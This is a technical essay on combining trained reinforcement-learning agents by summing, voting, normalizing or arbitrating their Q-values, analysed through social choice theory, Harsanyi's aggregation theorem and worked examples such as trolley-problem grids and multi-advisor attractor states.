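# Combining trained reinforcement-learning agents by averaging, voting, multiplying and sampling, read as social choice rules

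## Trained agents, combining rules and the test of coherence

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, an agent learns by trial and error to act in ways that earn more numerical reward from its environment. Engineers often train several such agents, called members, and then make them act as one. A combining rule turns the members' outputs into one action or one probability distribution over actions. It may average the members' value estimates, count their votes, multiply their action probabilities, or draw one member at random and follow it. Each method resembles one in social choice theory, the study of how people with separate preferences can reach a joint decision. Averaging resembles summing utilities, counting votes resembles plurality and rank voting, multiplying probabilities resembles pooling opinions, and drawing a member at random resembles a lottery among voters.

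A single agent that has learned one reward well behaves as if it were maximizing the expected value of one quantity, but a committee of such agents may not. Economists have long known that perfectly consistent people can choose inconsistently as a group, and the same can happen with neural networks. Whether the combined agent still acts like one maximizer depends on the rule used to combine the members. If it does not, the meaning of that failure depends on why the members disagree.

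### States, policies and Q-values

The standard model of an agent's situation is the Markov decision process:

(S, A, P, R, γ)

S is the set of states and A the set of actions. P(s′|s,a) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, R(s,a) is the reward for that action, and the discount factor γ, at least 0 and below 1, shrinks a reward for every step of delay. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, whatever came before. A policy maps states to actions or to probabilities of actions:

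π(a|s) = probability of taking action a in state s

The Q-value of an action is the expected discounted sum of future reward after taking it and then following a stated policy:

Q^π(s,a) = E[R(s₀,a₀) + γR(s₁,a₁) + γ²R(s₂,a₂) + …], with s₀ = s, a₀ = a, and π choosing every later action

The last condition is easy to overlook. A Q-value is a forecast, and it assumes something about who will be acting later on.

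Given its Q-values, an agent can choose greedily, which means taking the action with the largest one:

a = argmax Q(s,a′) over all actions a′

Or it can follow a softmax (Boltzmann) policy, which gives every action some chance and better actions a larger one:

π(a|s) = exp(Q(s,a)/T) / Σ exp(Q(s,a′)/T), summing over all actions a′

T is the temperature. At T = 1, an agent with Q-values of 10, 5, 1 and 4 for four actions takes the first action about 99% of the time. At T = 5, the probabilities are roughly 55%, 20%, 9% and 16%, so the agent's choices are much more random even though its Q-values are the same.

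An ensemble is a set of n members together with a combining rule F:

action, or distribution over actions = F(Q₁(s,·), …, Qₙ(s,·))

Some rules use the members' Q-values, some use only each member's ranking of the actions by Q-value, and some use only each member's top action. Others use the members' policies π₁, …, πₙ.

### Two reasons for members to disagree

Suppose first that all members learned from the same reward. There is then a right answer, the true Q-value, and the members' numbers are so many estimates of it. They differ because each network started from different random weights or saw different data. Combining them pools evidence, and statistics explains why that helps. Song, Suganthan and colleagues (2023), in *Ensemble Reinforcement Learning*, give the standard decomposition of the expected squared error of an average of N estimates:

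error = bias² + (1/N) × variance + (1 − 1/N) × covariance

Here variance is averaged over the members and covariance over pairs of members. If five unbiased members each have variance 4 and their errors are uncorrelated, their average has an expected squared error of 0.8. If each pair of errors has covariance 2, the expected squared error is 2.4. If all five make identical errors, it is 4, the same as for a single member. Averaging does not reduce the members' average bias, however their errors are related, so an ensemble whose members all overrate an action will overrate it too.

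Now suppose that the members have different rewards. For example, one delivery robot learned to be fast and another learned to save its battery. Both may have perfectly accurate Q-values and still rank the routes in opposite orders, and there is no single true Q-value for their average to approach. Any combining rule settles this conflict by weighting one reward against the other, and no amount of data could show that the weighting is correct.

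With unlimited training, disagreement caused by noise fades, but disagreement caused by different rewards remains. Both can occur together, since members with different rewards also make estimation errors. A rule that receives only the members' numbers then cannot separate the part of a gap caused by error from the part caused by different rewards.

### Members as voters

A social choice problem has voters, candidates, and a rule that turns the voters' ballots into a winner. In *Unifying Ensemble Methods for Q-learning via Social Choice Theory*, Chourasia and Singla (2019) treat each ensemble member as a voter, each action as a candidate, and the member's Q-values in the current state as its ballot, with a new election in each state the agent reaches. They showed that several existing algorithms choose the same action as a known voting rule. Letting members vote for their greedy actions is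 plurality voting, adding up their rankings is the Borda rule, and averaging their Q-values elects the candidate with the largest total utility. Sampling one member and taking its action corresponds, a little more loosely, to drawing a ballot at random.

The members of these ensembles all learn from the same reward, so they have different information but no opposed interests. Much of social choice theory, including Arrow's impossibility theorem, was developed for voters whose interests can conflict and whose rankings are all legitimate, with nobody mistaken. An ensemble can therefore use exactly the same formula as a voting rule even when the usual argument for that rule does not apply.

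### What a maximizer of expected utility is

Expected utility theory describes choices between lotteries, which are lists of outcomes with their probabilities. In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave the theory its best-known foundation, four axioms about an agent's preferences. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) restates these axioms for reinforcement learning, with whole histories of observations and actions as the outcomes.

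Completeness requires that the agent can compare any two lotteries, even if it is indifferent between them. Transitivity requires that if it ranks A at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, it ranks A at least as high as C. To illustrate independence, suppose the agent prefers an apple to a banana and is offered two coins with the same chance of heads. Both give chocolate on tails, but on heads one gives an apple and the other a banana. Independence requires the agent to prefer the apple coin whenever the chance of heads is above zero. Continuity requires that if the agent ranks the banana between the apple and the chocolate, there is some chance of heads at which it is indifferent between flipping the apple coin and taking the banana.

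The theorem is that preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function u that ranks lotteries in the same order and gives each lottery the average utility of its outcomes:

u(Σ pᵢhᵢ) = Σ pᵢu(hᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the probability of outcome hᵢ. The function u is unique except for its zero point and unit, so it still describes the same agent if we add any constant to it or multiply it by any positive number.

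The sizes of the utilities matter as well as their order, as an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* shows. The chance of rain is 60%. Staying dry while carrying an umbrella has utility 5, getting wet has 0, and walking dry with free hands has 10. Taking the umbrella then has expected utility 5, and leaving it has 4. If the three utilities are instead 4, 2 and 8, their order is the same, but leaving the umbrella now has the higher expected utility, 4.4 against 4. A ballot that only ranks the three outcomes would be identical in both cases, even though the better choice differs.

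A coherent agent chooses over all menus and lotteries as if it were maximizing the expectation of one fixed utility function, where a menu is the set of actions or policies available in a given decision. The "as if" is needed because coherence is a claim only about the pattern of choices. Several philosophers cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy object that being representable by a utility function is different from having one. For a committee of networks, this is hard to dispute, because nobody need have written the function down anywhere.

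Philosophers also contest the axioms as an account of rationality. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on rivals to expected utility, *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), lists the main challenges as infinite or unbounded value, incommensurable goods, imprecise probabilities and risk aversion. A combined agent that breaks an axiom is not a single expected-utility maximizer, but given these challenges, it is not necessarily a bad agent.

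The axioms give a utility for each whole history, but not the sum of step-by-step rewards that reinforcement learning usually assumes. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022) showed in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* that such a sum requires further constraints on preferences. They also showed that some goals cannot be expressed as a reward that depends only on the latest step, so an agent may pass the test of coherence and still have no ordinary reward function.

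### Why "optimal for some reward" is an empty test

A combined agent's policy is always optimal for some reward function, so finding such a function does not show that the agent is a maximizer.

Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell worked out which rewards make a given policy optimal in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). When the reward depends only on the state, a deterministic policy π is optimal exactly when

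(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0 for every action a

The factor (I − γP_π)⁻¹R lists how much reward the policy collects from each state onwards. P_π and P_a contain the probabilities of the next state under the policy and under action a. The condition therefore holds when the policy leads to next states that are at least as good, on average, as those reached by any other action. If the reward is a constant c, every state is worth c/(1 − γ), so the difference in value between the policy's next states and those of any other action is zero, and every policy meets the condition.

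Amin and Singh (2016) point out in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the constant reward remains consistent with an agent's behavior after any sequence of experiments in any number of environments.

Excluding constant rewards helps little, because every deterministic policy is also optimal for a reward that is 1 when the agent takes the action the policy prescribes and 0 otherwise. The policy earns the maximum of 1 at every step, and any departure from it earns less. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* discusses the same observation using a creature that only twitches, which is optimal behavior under some utility function.

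Softmax agents look like a harder case, because their training usually adds a bonus for randomness (entropy regularization). Jeon, Su and colleagues (2020), in *Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use regularization of this kind precisely to stop constant rewards from explaining everything. Under an entropy bonus a constant reward favors the uniformly random policy and no other. But a different reward fills the gap. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) restates a formula that gives, for any policy with no zero probabilities, all the rewards that make it optimal, and the simplest of them is

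R(s,a) = log π(a|s)

So every such policy is optimal for the reward given by its own logarithm. A linear average of the members' policies and a randomly generated policy both pass this test.

The test becomes informative once a single reward has to explain behavior in many situations. Amin and Singh proved that an experimenter who can choose the environments freely can recover any non-constant reward, up to its unit and zero point, from a small number of experiments. One situation can be too few even with perfect data. In a numerical example in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021), a reward fitted to one fully known policy closely reproduced that policy but differed from the true reward. A new environment, like a new menu, changes which outcomes the agent can reach, so a useful test of coherence has to compare choices with one another.

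### Four checks

Four such comparisons cover most of what can go wrong when agents combine.

1. The menu check: if the combined agent picks x from a menu, and other options then disappear while x remains, it still picks x.
2. The lottery check: if it picks x over y, it also picks "x with probability p, otherwise z" over "y with probability p, otherwise z", for every z and every p above zero.
3. The plan check: if it settles on a plan at the start, and the world behaves as the plan allowed for, it carries out the rest of the plan when the time comes.
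4. The unanimity check: it never settles on an outcome when every member assigns a higher value to another one on the menu.

The menu check rules out cyclic choices as well as arbitrary ones. If an agent picks x over y, y over z, and z over x, then whichever option it picks from a menu of all three, there is a smaller menu containing that option and one other from which it will pick the other.

The lottery check is the independence condition again, and an agent that fails it tends to fail the plan check too. Suppose an agent prefers an apple to a banana but chooses the banana coin over the apple coin. When the coin lands heads, it is due the banana but would now rather have an apple, even though its plan already allowed for heads. An agent with one fixed utility over whole histories avoids this, because the best plan from the start contains the best continuation from every point it can reach.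 A combined agent is at more risk because it applies its rule afresh in each state, and the rule may favor one member at the start and another halfway through.

Unlike the other checks, the unanimity check ties the combined agent to its members. An agent that always did what all its members liked least could be perfectly coherent. Harsanyi's theorem shows, roughly, that a coherent combination that also respects unanimity maximizes a weighted sum of the members' utilities. The checks don't ensure fairness, since a rule that always obeys member 1 and ignores the rest passes all four.

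The checks need two conventions, or they become as empty as the test they replace. First, reliably picking x over y counts as a strict preference, which rules out the explanation that the agent is indifferent to everything. Second, x counts as the same outcome whatever else was on the menu. Otherwise "b when c was available" and "b when c was not" could count as two different outcomes, and no pattern of choices would be inconsistent.

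Rules that output probabilities can also fail the test of coherence. A lottery's utility is the average of the utilities of its outcomes, weighted by their probabilities, so it cannot exceed the utility of the best outcome. A coherent agent therefore mixes two actions only when their utilities are equal. Even a single softmax agent fails this test unless its utility includes a bonus for randomness.

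The meaning of a failed check depends on why the members disagree. If they share a reward, an agent that fails the menu check has chosen wrongly at least once, since x cannot be both better and worse than y. Unanimity is weaker evidence in this case than it looks, because five members can share one bias. If the members have different rewards, the agent may not have made a mistake in any single choice, and the failure shows only that no one fixed trade-off between the members explains all its choices.

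### Five members and four actions

The following example has five members and one decision among four actions. Each entry is the value that the member assigns to the action.

| Member | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| 2 | 10 | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| 3 | 0 | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| 4 | 0 | 5 | 40 | 4 |
| 5 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 10 |

Four reasonable rules pick four different actions from this table. The unanimity check does not rule out any of them, because each action is the clear favorite of at least one member.

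How to treat the 40 in member 4's row depends on whether the five members share a reward. If they do, member 4 is probably wrong, since the other four estimate c at 1, and a rule that discounts outliers looks sensible. If their rewards differ, the 40 may be an accurate estimate of what c would earn for member 4, and discounting it favors the other members. Members 1 and 2, whose numbers are identical, pose a similar problem. If they are estimating a shared reward, they may have made the same errors, in which case the second adds no evidence, but if the members' rewards differ, each of the two has a separate claim on a.

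It is also unclear whether 40 is a large number. The unit of a utility is arbitrary, so dividing member 4's whole row by 10 would turn the 40 into a 4 without changing any of that member's own greedy choices. Members with a shared reward have a common unit, but when their rewards differ, someone has to supply one. Decision theorists call this the problem of interpersonal comparison. Adding the members' numbers together already assumes a common unit.

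## Averaging Q-values as a utilitarian sum

The simplest way to combine members that output Q-values is to add the values up, with a weight for each member, and take the action with the largest total:

a = argmax Σᵢ wᵢQᵢ(s,a′) over all actions a′

Summing Q-values with equal weights selects the same action as averaging them, since dividing every total by the number of members does not change which one is largest. In the table of five members and four actions, a totals 20, b 22, c 44 and d 26. The combined agent takes c because member 4's Q-value for c is 40. Without member 4, d would win with a total of 22.

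Utilitarians judge an outcome by the total well-being it contains, and the formula adds up Q-values in the same way. It takes the Q-values as given, although learning them requires some care when the members share control of one agent.

As long as the weights are positive and stay fixed, the rule passes the menu, lottery and unanimity checks. Each action has one total, whatever else is on the menu, so removing other actions cannot reverse the order of the two that remain. If every member values y above x, then y has the larger total. And the total for a lottery is the average of its outcomes' totals:

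Σᵢ wᵢ[pQᵢ(x) + (1 − p)Qᵢ(z)] = pΣᵢ wᵢQᵢ(x) + (1 − p)Σᵢ wᵢQᵢ(z)

The rule also passes the plan check if the members use the same discount factor and probabilities. The weighted sum of their rewards is then an ordinary reward, which the combined agent can pursue as any single agent would.

### Why a coherent group has to add

Many rules might be coherent, but the unanimity requirement leaves only weighted sums. The economist John Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, derived this from three premises:

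1. Each member's preferences over lotteries satisfy the axioms of expected utility.
2. The group's preferences satisfy them too.
3. If every member is indifferent between two lotteries, so is the group.

It follows that the group's utility is a weighted sum of the members' utilities, plus a constant:

U = Σᵢ wᵢuᵢ + constant

These premises allow zero and even negative weights. *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025) strengthens the third premise by also requiring the group to prefer a lottery that is better for someone and at least as good for everyone else. This makes all the weights positive.

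Here is their proof, slightly simplified, for two members whose utilities run from 0 to 1. Write (x, y) for an outcome worth x to member 1 and y to member 2. The group is indifferent whenever both members are, so its utility U depends only on x and y. Let U(0, 0) be 0.

Now compare two coin flips. The first gives (x, y) on heads and (0, 0) on tails. The second gives (x, 0) on heads and (0, y) on tails. Member 1 expects x/2 from either flip and member 2 expects y/2, so both are indifferent, and the group must be indifferent too. Since the group maximizes expected utility,

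½U(x, y) + ½U(0, 0) = ½U(x, 0) + ½U(0, y)

and therefore U(x, y) = U(x, 0) + U(0, y). The coin flips have split the group's utility into one part for each member.

Each part must also be a straight line. Member 1 is indifferent between (x, 0) for sure and a lottery that gives (1, 0) with probability x and (0, 0) otherwise. Member 2 gets 0 in every case and doesn't care. The group is then indifferent as well, so U(x, 0) = x·U(1, 0). The same argument for member 2 gives U(0, y) = y·U(0, 1). Put together:

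U(x, y) = w₁x + w₂y, with w₁ = U(1, 0) and w₂ = U(0, 1)

A group that instead added the square roots of its members' utilities would respect unanimity about sure outcomes, but it would violate one of the premises when choosing between lotteries.

The sketch assumes that outcomes such as (x, 0) exist, meaning that one member's result can vary while the other's stays fixed. Other proofs do not need this assumption. Peitler and Schlag (2024), in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, use linear algebra on a table with one row of utilities per member. Their argument also shows that the theorem constrains a single small decision very little. If the rows are varied enough, weighted sums of them can produce any utilities for the actions on the menu. The rows of the five-member table are varied enough to produce any four numbers if negative weights are allowed. As with finding a reward that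 makes a policy optimal, the requirement becomes informative only when the same weights must apply to many decisions.

*Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (2023) restates Harsanyi's theorem for value functions in reinforcement learning and points out its hidden assumption that all the members and the group use the same probabilities. The theorem fails when subjective probabilities differ. It therefore applies to only one of the two kinds of disagreement, the one Harsanyi had in mind, in which members have different rewards but accurate knowledge of the same environment. Members that share a reward but estimate it differently disagree about what will happen, so the justification for averaging them is statistical and does not depend on the theorem.

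Real networks will also satisfy unanimity only approximately. Nascimento (2025), in *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation*, shows that if the group's utility violates the unanimity conditions by no more than some margin, it still lies within half that margin of a weighted sum.

The theorem doesn't determine the weights. In the proof, w₁ is the group's utility for an outcome in which member 1 gets its best result and member 2 its worst, and no premise fixes that value. Harsanyi compared the situation to decisions under uncertainty, in a passage that Gustafsson and Kowalczyk quote. He argued that a rational person has to act as if he had compared different people's utilities, just as he has to act as if he assigned probabilities to hypotheses even when he has too little evidence to do so objectively. So an engineer who picks weights has made such a comparison, with or without a good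 basis for it.

### The unit of each member's values

Suppose that someone rescales every member of the five-member table so that its best action is worth 10. Members 1, 2 and 5 stay as they are. Member 3's values double, and member 4's shrink to a quarter. No member's preferences have changed, but the totals have:

| | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original values | 20 | 22 | 44 | 26 |
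| Best action worth 10 | 20 | 23.25 | 15 | 27 |

The winner changes from c to d, and c drops to last place. Both agents are coherent, but they maximize different weighted sums, and the members' preferences alone don't determine which is right.

A team that designs all the rewards together can choose them with the exchange rate in mind. Simpkins and Isbell (2019), in *Composable Modular Reinforcement Learning*, wanted to let programmers reuse members (they call them modules) that other people had written, with rewards on unrelated scales. Their test world is a 5 × 5 grid on which a bunny has to find food and avoid a wolf. The FindFood module gets 1 for finding food and −0.1 for every step without it. The AvoidWolf module gets −1 for meeting the wolf and 0.1 for every step without meeting it. The agent adds the two modules' Q-values and takes the action with the highest sum.

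After AvoidWolf's reward was multiplied by 10 to imitate a module from another author, the summed agent's learning curve leveled off at a clearly lower score. The agent scored 1 for food, 0.5 for a safe step without food and 0 for meeting the wolf.

The drop comes from the change in the summed rewards. With the original rewards, the two modules together get 1.1 for a step that finds food, 0 for an ordinary step and −1.1 for meeting the wolf. These sums match the score up to a change of unit and zero point, so the summed agent was already pursuing what the experiment measured. After the change, the three sums are 2, 0.9 and −10.1. Finding food is still worth 1.1 more than an ordinary step, but meeting the wolf is now 11 worse than one. The agent is still coherent, but it would give up almost ten meals to avoid one encounter, a trade-off that nobody chose.

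In Simpkins and Isbell's remedy, Arbi-Q, an extra learner called the arbitrator observes the state and picks a module, and the agent takes that module's preferred action. The modules' values are never added. The arbitrator learns Q-values for following each module, so it can learn to pick AvoidWolf when the wolf is close and FindFood when it is far away. Multiplying a module's reward by 10 leaves its preferred action unchanged, and Arbi-Q's learning curves showed no damage from this change.

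But the arbitrator needs its own reward, and in this experiment Simpkins and Isbell used the score. This makes the comparison lopsided, because after the rescaling Arbi-Q still trained on the measure of success and the summed agent did not. The arbitrator's reward also contains the missing exchange rate, since a programmer decided that a meal is as much better than a safe step as meeting the wolf is worse. Arbi-Q can behave like a maximizer of that reward, but only among its modules' first choices, so it can never take an action that every module ranks second.

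*Action Selection For Composable Modular Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Gupta, Anand and colleagues, 2021) removed that restriction with a system called GRACIAS. Its arbitrator also learns from a separate global reward, but outputs a weight between 0 and 1 for each module in each state. The agent then maximizes the weighted sum of the modules' Q-values. Equal weights give the plain sum, and a weight of 1 for one module and 0 for the rest gives Arbi-Q. The modules are deep networks, so the method also works on raw screen images.

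Gupta and colleagues ran it on a racetrack, a bunny world and the Atari game Qbert, with five training runs per method. When the modules' scales were badly mismatched, the plain sum settled on poor policies. In the bunny world, where the food rewards were now larger, the agent neglected the predator. Arbi-Q was unaffected by scale but learned slowly and ended with worse policies than GRACIAS. They had picked the mismatched rewards because the plain sum did badly on them, so those curves illustrate a possible failure but don't measure how common it is. Qbert gives stronger evidence against the plain sum, which never learned a good policy there even with the better-matched rewards. They suspect that a module's importance in Qbert varies from state to state, which fixed weights can't capture.

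State-dependent weights can leave every member worse off, which is a problem if the members' rewards are what ultimately matters. Suppose that in one state only member 1 has any weight, and the agent takes an action that gains 1 for member 1 and loses 10 for member 2. In the next state only member 2 has any weight, and the agent makes the opposite trade. Both members end up 9 worse off than if the agent had done nothing twice. Each step maximized a weighted sum of the members' utilities, yet the pair of steps fails the unanimity check. Such losses need not be a flaw in GRACIAS, whose goal is to earn the global reward rather than to satisfy its modules, but they would be a flaw in a committee with no goal beyond those of its members.

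### Dividing by the spread

Another response to the scale problem is to compute the weights from the Q-values, so that nobody has to supply an exchange rate. Ecoffet and Lehman (2021) did this in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* for an agent that is unsure which moral theory is right. Each theory is a member with its own reward and a credence Cᵢ, the designer's degree of belief in that theory. They wanted a theory's influence to depend on its credence and not on the units of its reward.

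Their method, variance voting, measures how widely each theory's Q-values spread over the k available actions, where μᵢ(s) is the theory's average Q-value in state s:

σᵢ² = E[(1/k) Σₐ (Qᵢ(s,a) − μᵢ(s))²]

The expectation runs over the states that the agent encounters under its own policy. In each state the agent then takes

a = argmax Σᵢ Cᵢ(Qᵢ(s,a′) − μᵢ(s)) / √(σᵢ² + ε) over all actions a′

Here ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero when a theory always gives every action the same value. Multiplying a theory's reward by 10 multiplies both the numerator and the spread by 10, so the vote stays the same. Subtracting μᵢ(s) doesn't affect the choice because it shifts every action equally. The rule is therefore equivalent to a weighted sum with weights of about Cᵢ/σᵢ.

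The experiments use grid versions of the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will hit X people unless the agent diverts it onto a track with one person. The utilitarian reward subtracts 1 for each person harmed. The deontological reward, based on rules about what one may do, subtracts 1 if the agent diverts the trolley and nothing if it stands by. With equal credence in the two theories and a plain sum, diverting is better when X is above 2. If the designer had written the same deontological objection as −10, diverting would be better only when X is above 11, which is outside the range of 1 to 10 that Ecoffet and Lehman used. Variance voting gave the same decisions on both scales.

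In the double trolley problem, the agent can push a large man onto the track, divert the trolley toward two people, or do nothing. For one isolated decision with X = 10, the formula gives these values:

| | Push | Divert | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism, original | −1 | −2 | −10 |
| Deontology, original | −4 | −1 | 0 |
| Utilitarianism, normalized | 0.83 | 0.58 | −1.41 |
| Deontology, normalized | −1.37 | 0.39 | 0.98 |

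Neither theory ranks diverting first, but at equal credence it scores highest, at about 1.0 against −0.5 for pushing and −0.4 for doing nothing. In this example, diverting wins for any utilitarian credence between about 23% and 88%. The trained agents behaved similarly, diverting the trolley when the credences were fairly close, and more readily as X grew. Nash voting, a rival method in which theories cast votes from a limited budget, almost never produced this compromise. The compromise comes more from adding the values than from normalizing them, since the original values also favor diverting, at −3 against −5 and −10.

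Ecoffet and Lehman found a problem when they added a "doomsday" action to the simple trolley problem. The action is worth −300 under utilitarianism and −10 under deontology, so it is the worst option under both and the agent never takes it. But with the action available, the agent did nothing in many cases where it had previously diverted the trolley. The doomsday action increases the spread of the utilitarian values far more than that of the deontological ones, and dividing the utilitarian values by their larger spread makes the utilitarian penalty for hitting X people very small.

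In a simplified calculation that treats the dilemma as a single decision, with equal credence and X spread evenly from 1 to 10, the agent diverts the trolley when X is above about 6. Once the doomsday action is added, X would have to exceed 32. The experiments plot decisions over a fine grid of credences and values of X but use only one training run per variant, so they are better evidence for the direction of the shift than for its exact size.

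Deleting any action that all members dislike would fix this case. Ecoffet and Lehman note that the fix is fragile, because a third theory that favored doomsday would bring the action back into consideration, even with a tiny credence.

The spread also depends on what the agent does, since the expectation covers only states that it visits. In one constructed environment, this prevents the weights from ever settling. In the first state, theory 1 favors going right and theory 2 favors going left, by equal margins. If the agent goes left, it reaches a state in which theory 1 has less at stake. The average variances are then 1,252 for theory 1 and 1,300 for theory 2, which gives theory 1 slightly more weight, so the agent switches to going right. There, theory 2 has less at stake and gains the greater weight, so the agent switches back. The trolley experiments showed nothing worse than small oscillations,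 so such cycles may be rare.

### Weights computed from the menu

Once the variances stop changing, variance voting is an ordinary weighted sum, and the agent maximizes a single combined reward within that environment. When the environment changes or a new action becomes available, the agent recomputes the variances and maximizes a different combined reward. Its choices are coherent under each set of variances, but no single utility function accounts for all of them.

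The five-member table shows the same failure with an even simpler normalization, which sets each member's worst action on the menu to 0 and its best to 1. The totals are then 2 for a, 2.21 for b, 1.3 for c and 2.57 for d, so the agent takes d. If a and c are removed, each member gives 1 to whichever of b and d it prefers and 0 to the other. Members 1 to 4 prefer b, though only by 5 to 4, so b wins with a total of 4 to d's 1. Removing two losing actions has switched the agent's choice from d to b. Variance voting makes the same reversal when applied to this decision alone.

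With two actions, these normalizations become a majority vote, because they erase every difference in strength of preference. Peitler and Schlag borrow an example of this. Under one option, four children each get 1,001 toys and a fifth child dies. Under the other, the four get 1,000 toys each and the fifth child lives. If only these options count, each child's best is 1 and worst is 0, and the option with the extra toys wins 4 to 1. If the scale also includes the possibility of each of the other children dying, one toy has almost no weight.

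Peitler and Schlag prove that a choice of this kind is unavoidable. If a group's preferences satisfy the expected-utility axioms, respect unanimity and treat all members alike, they cannot both stay the same when the menu shrinks and ignore how members feel about options outside the menu. Replacing the first of these two demands with a weaker version leads to normalization from 0 to 1 on the current menu. Replacing the second with a weaker version leads to the same normalization over all possible options, available or not. They regard both as defensible, since the available alternatives can matter to what is fair. But only normalization over all possible options gives the same utility function for every menu.

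For a committee of trained agents, this means computing each member's scale once, over a fixed reference set of actions or environments, and keeping it fixed. If the reference set is the four original actions, b keeps its 2.21 and d its 2.57 after a and c are removed, and the agent still takes d. But someone has to choose the reference set, and that choice in effect sets the weights. For example, if the set includes the doomsday action, the utilitarian objection to hitting X people stays tiny even in places where doomsday is impossible.

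## Which future a Q-value assumes when several agents share control

A total of Q-values measures the members' combined welfare only if each Q-value correctly forecasts what its member will receive. Members trained alone don't supply such forecasts. In Q-learning, the standard method, a member values an action by its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best next action:

Qᵢ*(s,a) = E[Rᵢ(s,a) + γ max Qᵢ*(s′,a′)], with the maximum over all actions a′

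"Best" here means best for member i's own reward. The maximum therefore assumes that member i will choose every later action, which is usually false in a committee whose members want different things.

### An agent that waits forever

Suppose that two members share control of one agent, which has three actions. Left ends the episode and pays member 1 one unit. Right ends it and pays member 2 one unit. Waiting pays nothing and returns the agent to the start. The discount factor is 0.9. A member with sole control could wait now and collect its unit on the next step, so each member values waiting at 0.9:

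| | Left | Right | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Member 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Total | 1 | 1 | 1.8 |

The combined agent waits, and because it faces the same totals on every step, it waits forever and both members get nothing. Neither member has made an estimation error, since each 0.9 is exactly right if that member takes over on the next step. But they cannot both take over, and no policy earns the two of them more than 1 in total.

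The example comes from *Multi-Advisor Reinforcement Learning* (Laroche, Fatemi and colleagues, 2017), which gives it for any two rewards r₁ and r₂. With discount factor γ, the agent waits whenever γ(r₁ + r₂) is larger than both r₁ and r₂. It therefore waits at any γ above 0.5 if the rewards are equal, and at any γ above 0.75 if one is three times the other. The problem gets worse with more members. If ten members each have their own exit worth one unit, the summed value of waiting is 10γ, and the agent waits at any γ above 0.1.

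The agent strictly prefers waiting, so breaking ties at random would not help. Laroche and colleagues compare it to Buridan's ass, the donkey that dies because it cannot choose between food and water, but the donkey faces a tie.

Waiting forever fails the unanimity check, because both members would rather flip a coin between left and right, which is worth 0.5 to each. The agent's choices are also inconsistent across environments. If waiting ended the episode with nothing for anyone, its total would be 0 and the agent would go left or right instead. Waiting gives both members nothing in both environments, yet the agent chooses it in one and rejects it in the other, so no fixed utility function of what the members receive explains both choices.

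This problem affects members less when they share a reward. If they have all learned perfectly, they agree on which actions are best, and each one's Q-values assume a future that the committee will carry out. Estimation errors bring back some of the mismatch, which shrinks as the errors shrink.

### Attractors

Adding up the members' Q-learning equations puts a sum of maxima where a single agent with the summed reward would have a maximum of sums:

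Σᵢ wᵢ max Qᵢ(s′,a′) ≥ max Σᵢ wᵢQᵢ(s′,a′)

With positive weights, the two sides are equal only if some action is best for every member. The total therefore overrates states in which the members disagree, and the agent tends to move toward them. Laroche and colleagues call a state an attractor if staying there for one more step has a higher total than any action that leads elsewhere. An agent in such a state stays if it can, and otherwise may wander among similar states without ever reaching a goal.

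In one of their examples, an agent stands against a wall, with three fruits each two steps away in the other three directions. Each fruit has its own member, which gets a reward of 1 when the agent eats it. A step toward one fruit is a step away from the other two, so the members' Q-values for it add up to γ + 2γ³. Walking into the wall leaves every distance unchanged, so its Q-values add up to 3γ². At a discount factor of 0.9, these totals are 2.36 and 2.43, so the agent walks into the wall forever. The same happens at any discount factor between 0.5 and 1.

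These members' interests don't conflict, since one agent could eat all three fruits in turn. A designer who splits a goal into parts can therefore produce an agent that achieves none of them.

Laroche and colleagues proved that either of two conditions rules out attractors. The first is that no member ever rates an action as worse than losing a turn. This can hold in scheduling, where each member is responsible for the progress of one task, but it fails in navigation because a step can lead away from a goal. The second is a discount factor of at most 1/(k − 1), where k is the number of actions, in a deterministic environment where the agent can undo every action and no reward is negative. With four directions of movement, the limit is 1/3. At that limit, a reward ten steps away keeps less than 0.002% of its value, compared with 35% at a discount factor of 0.9. An agent that meets this condition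 avoids attractors largely by ignoring distant rewards.

### Learning the values of the shared policy

The repair relies on the fact that Q-values are linear in the reward as long as the policy stays fixed. The expectation of a sum is the sum of the expectations, so for any policy π,

Σᵢ wᵢQᵢ^π(s,a) = E[Σₜ γᵗ Σᵢ wᵢRᵢ(sₜ,aₜ)] = Q^π(s,a) for the reward Σᵢ wᵢRᵢ

Q-values are linear in the reward only if the members use the same discount factor and the same policy π for every later step. Optimal Q-values are not linear, because each member's optimal values belong to a different policy.

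The waiting example has these totals under different assumptions about what the agent will do after the first step:

| Assumed future | Left | Right | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each member takes over | 1 | 1 | 1.8 |
| The agent always goes left | 1 | 1 | 0.9 |
| The agent acts at random | 1 | 1 | 0.86 |
| The agent always waits | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Leaving has the higher total under any single policy the agent could follow. Waiting scores higher only in the first row, which describes a future that cannot happen.

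Russell and Zimdars (2003), in *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, built an architecture on this principle. Each member, which they call a subagent, has its own reward function and its own learning process. In every state it sends a Q-value for each action to a central arbitrator, which takes the action with the largest sum. The members learn with SARSA, a method named after the sequence of state, action, reward, state and action that it uses:

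Qᵢ(s,a) ← Qᵢ(s,a) + α[rᵢ + γQᵢ(s′,a′) − Qᵢ(s,a)]

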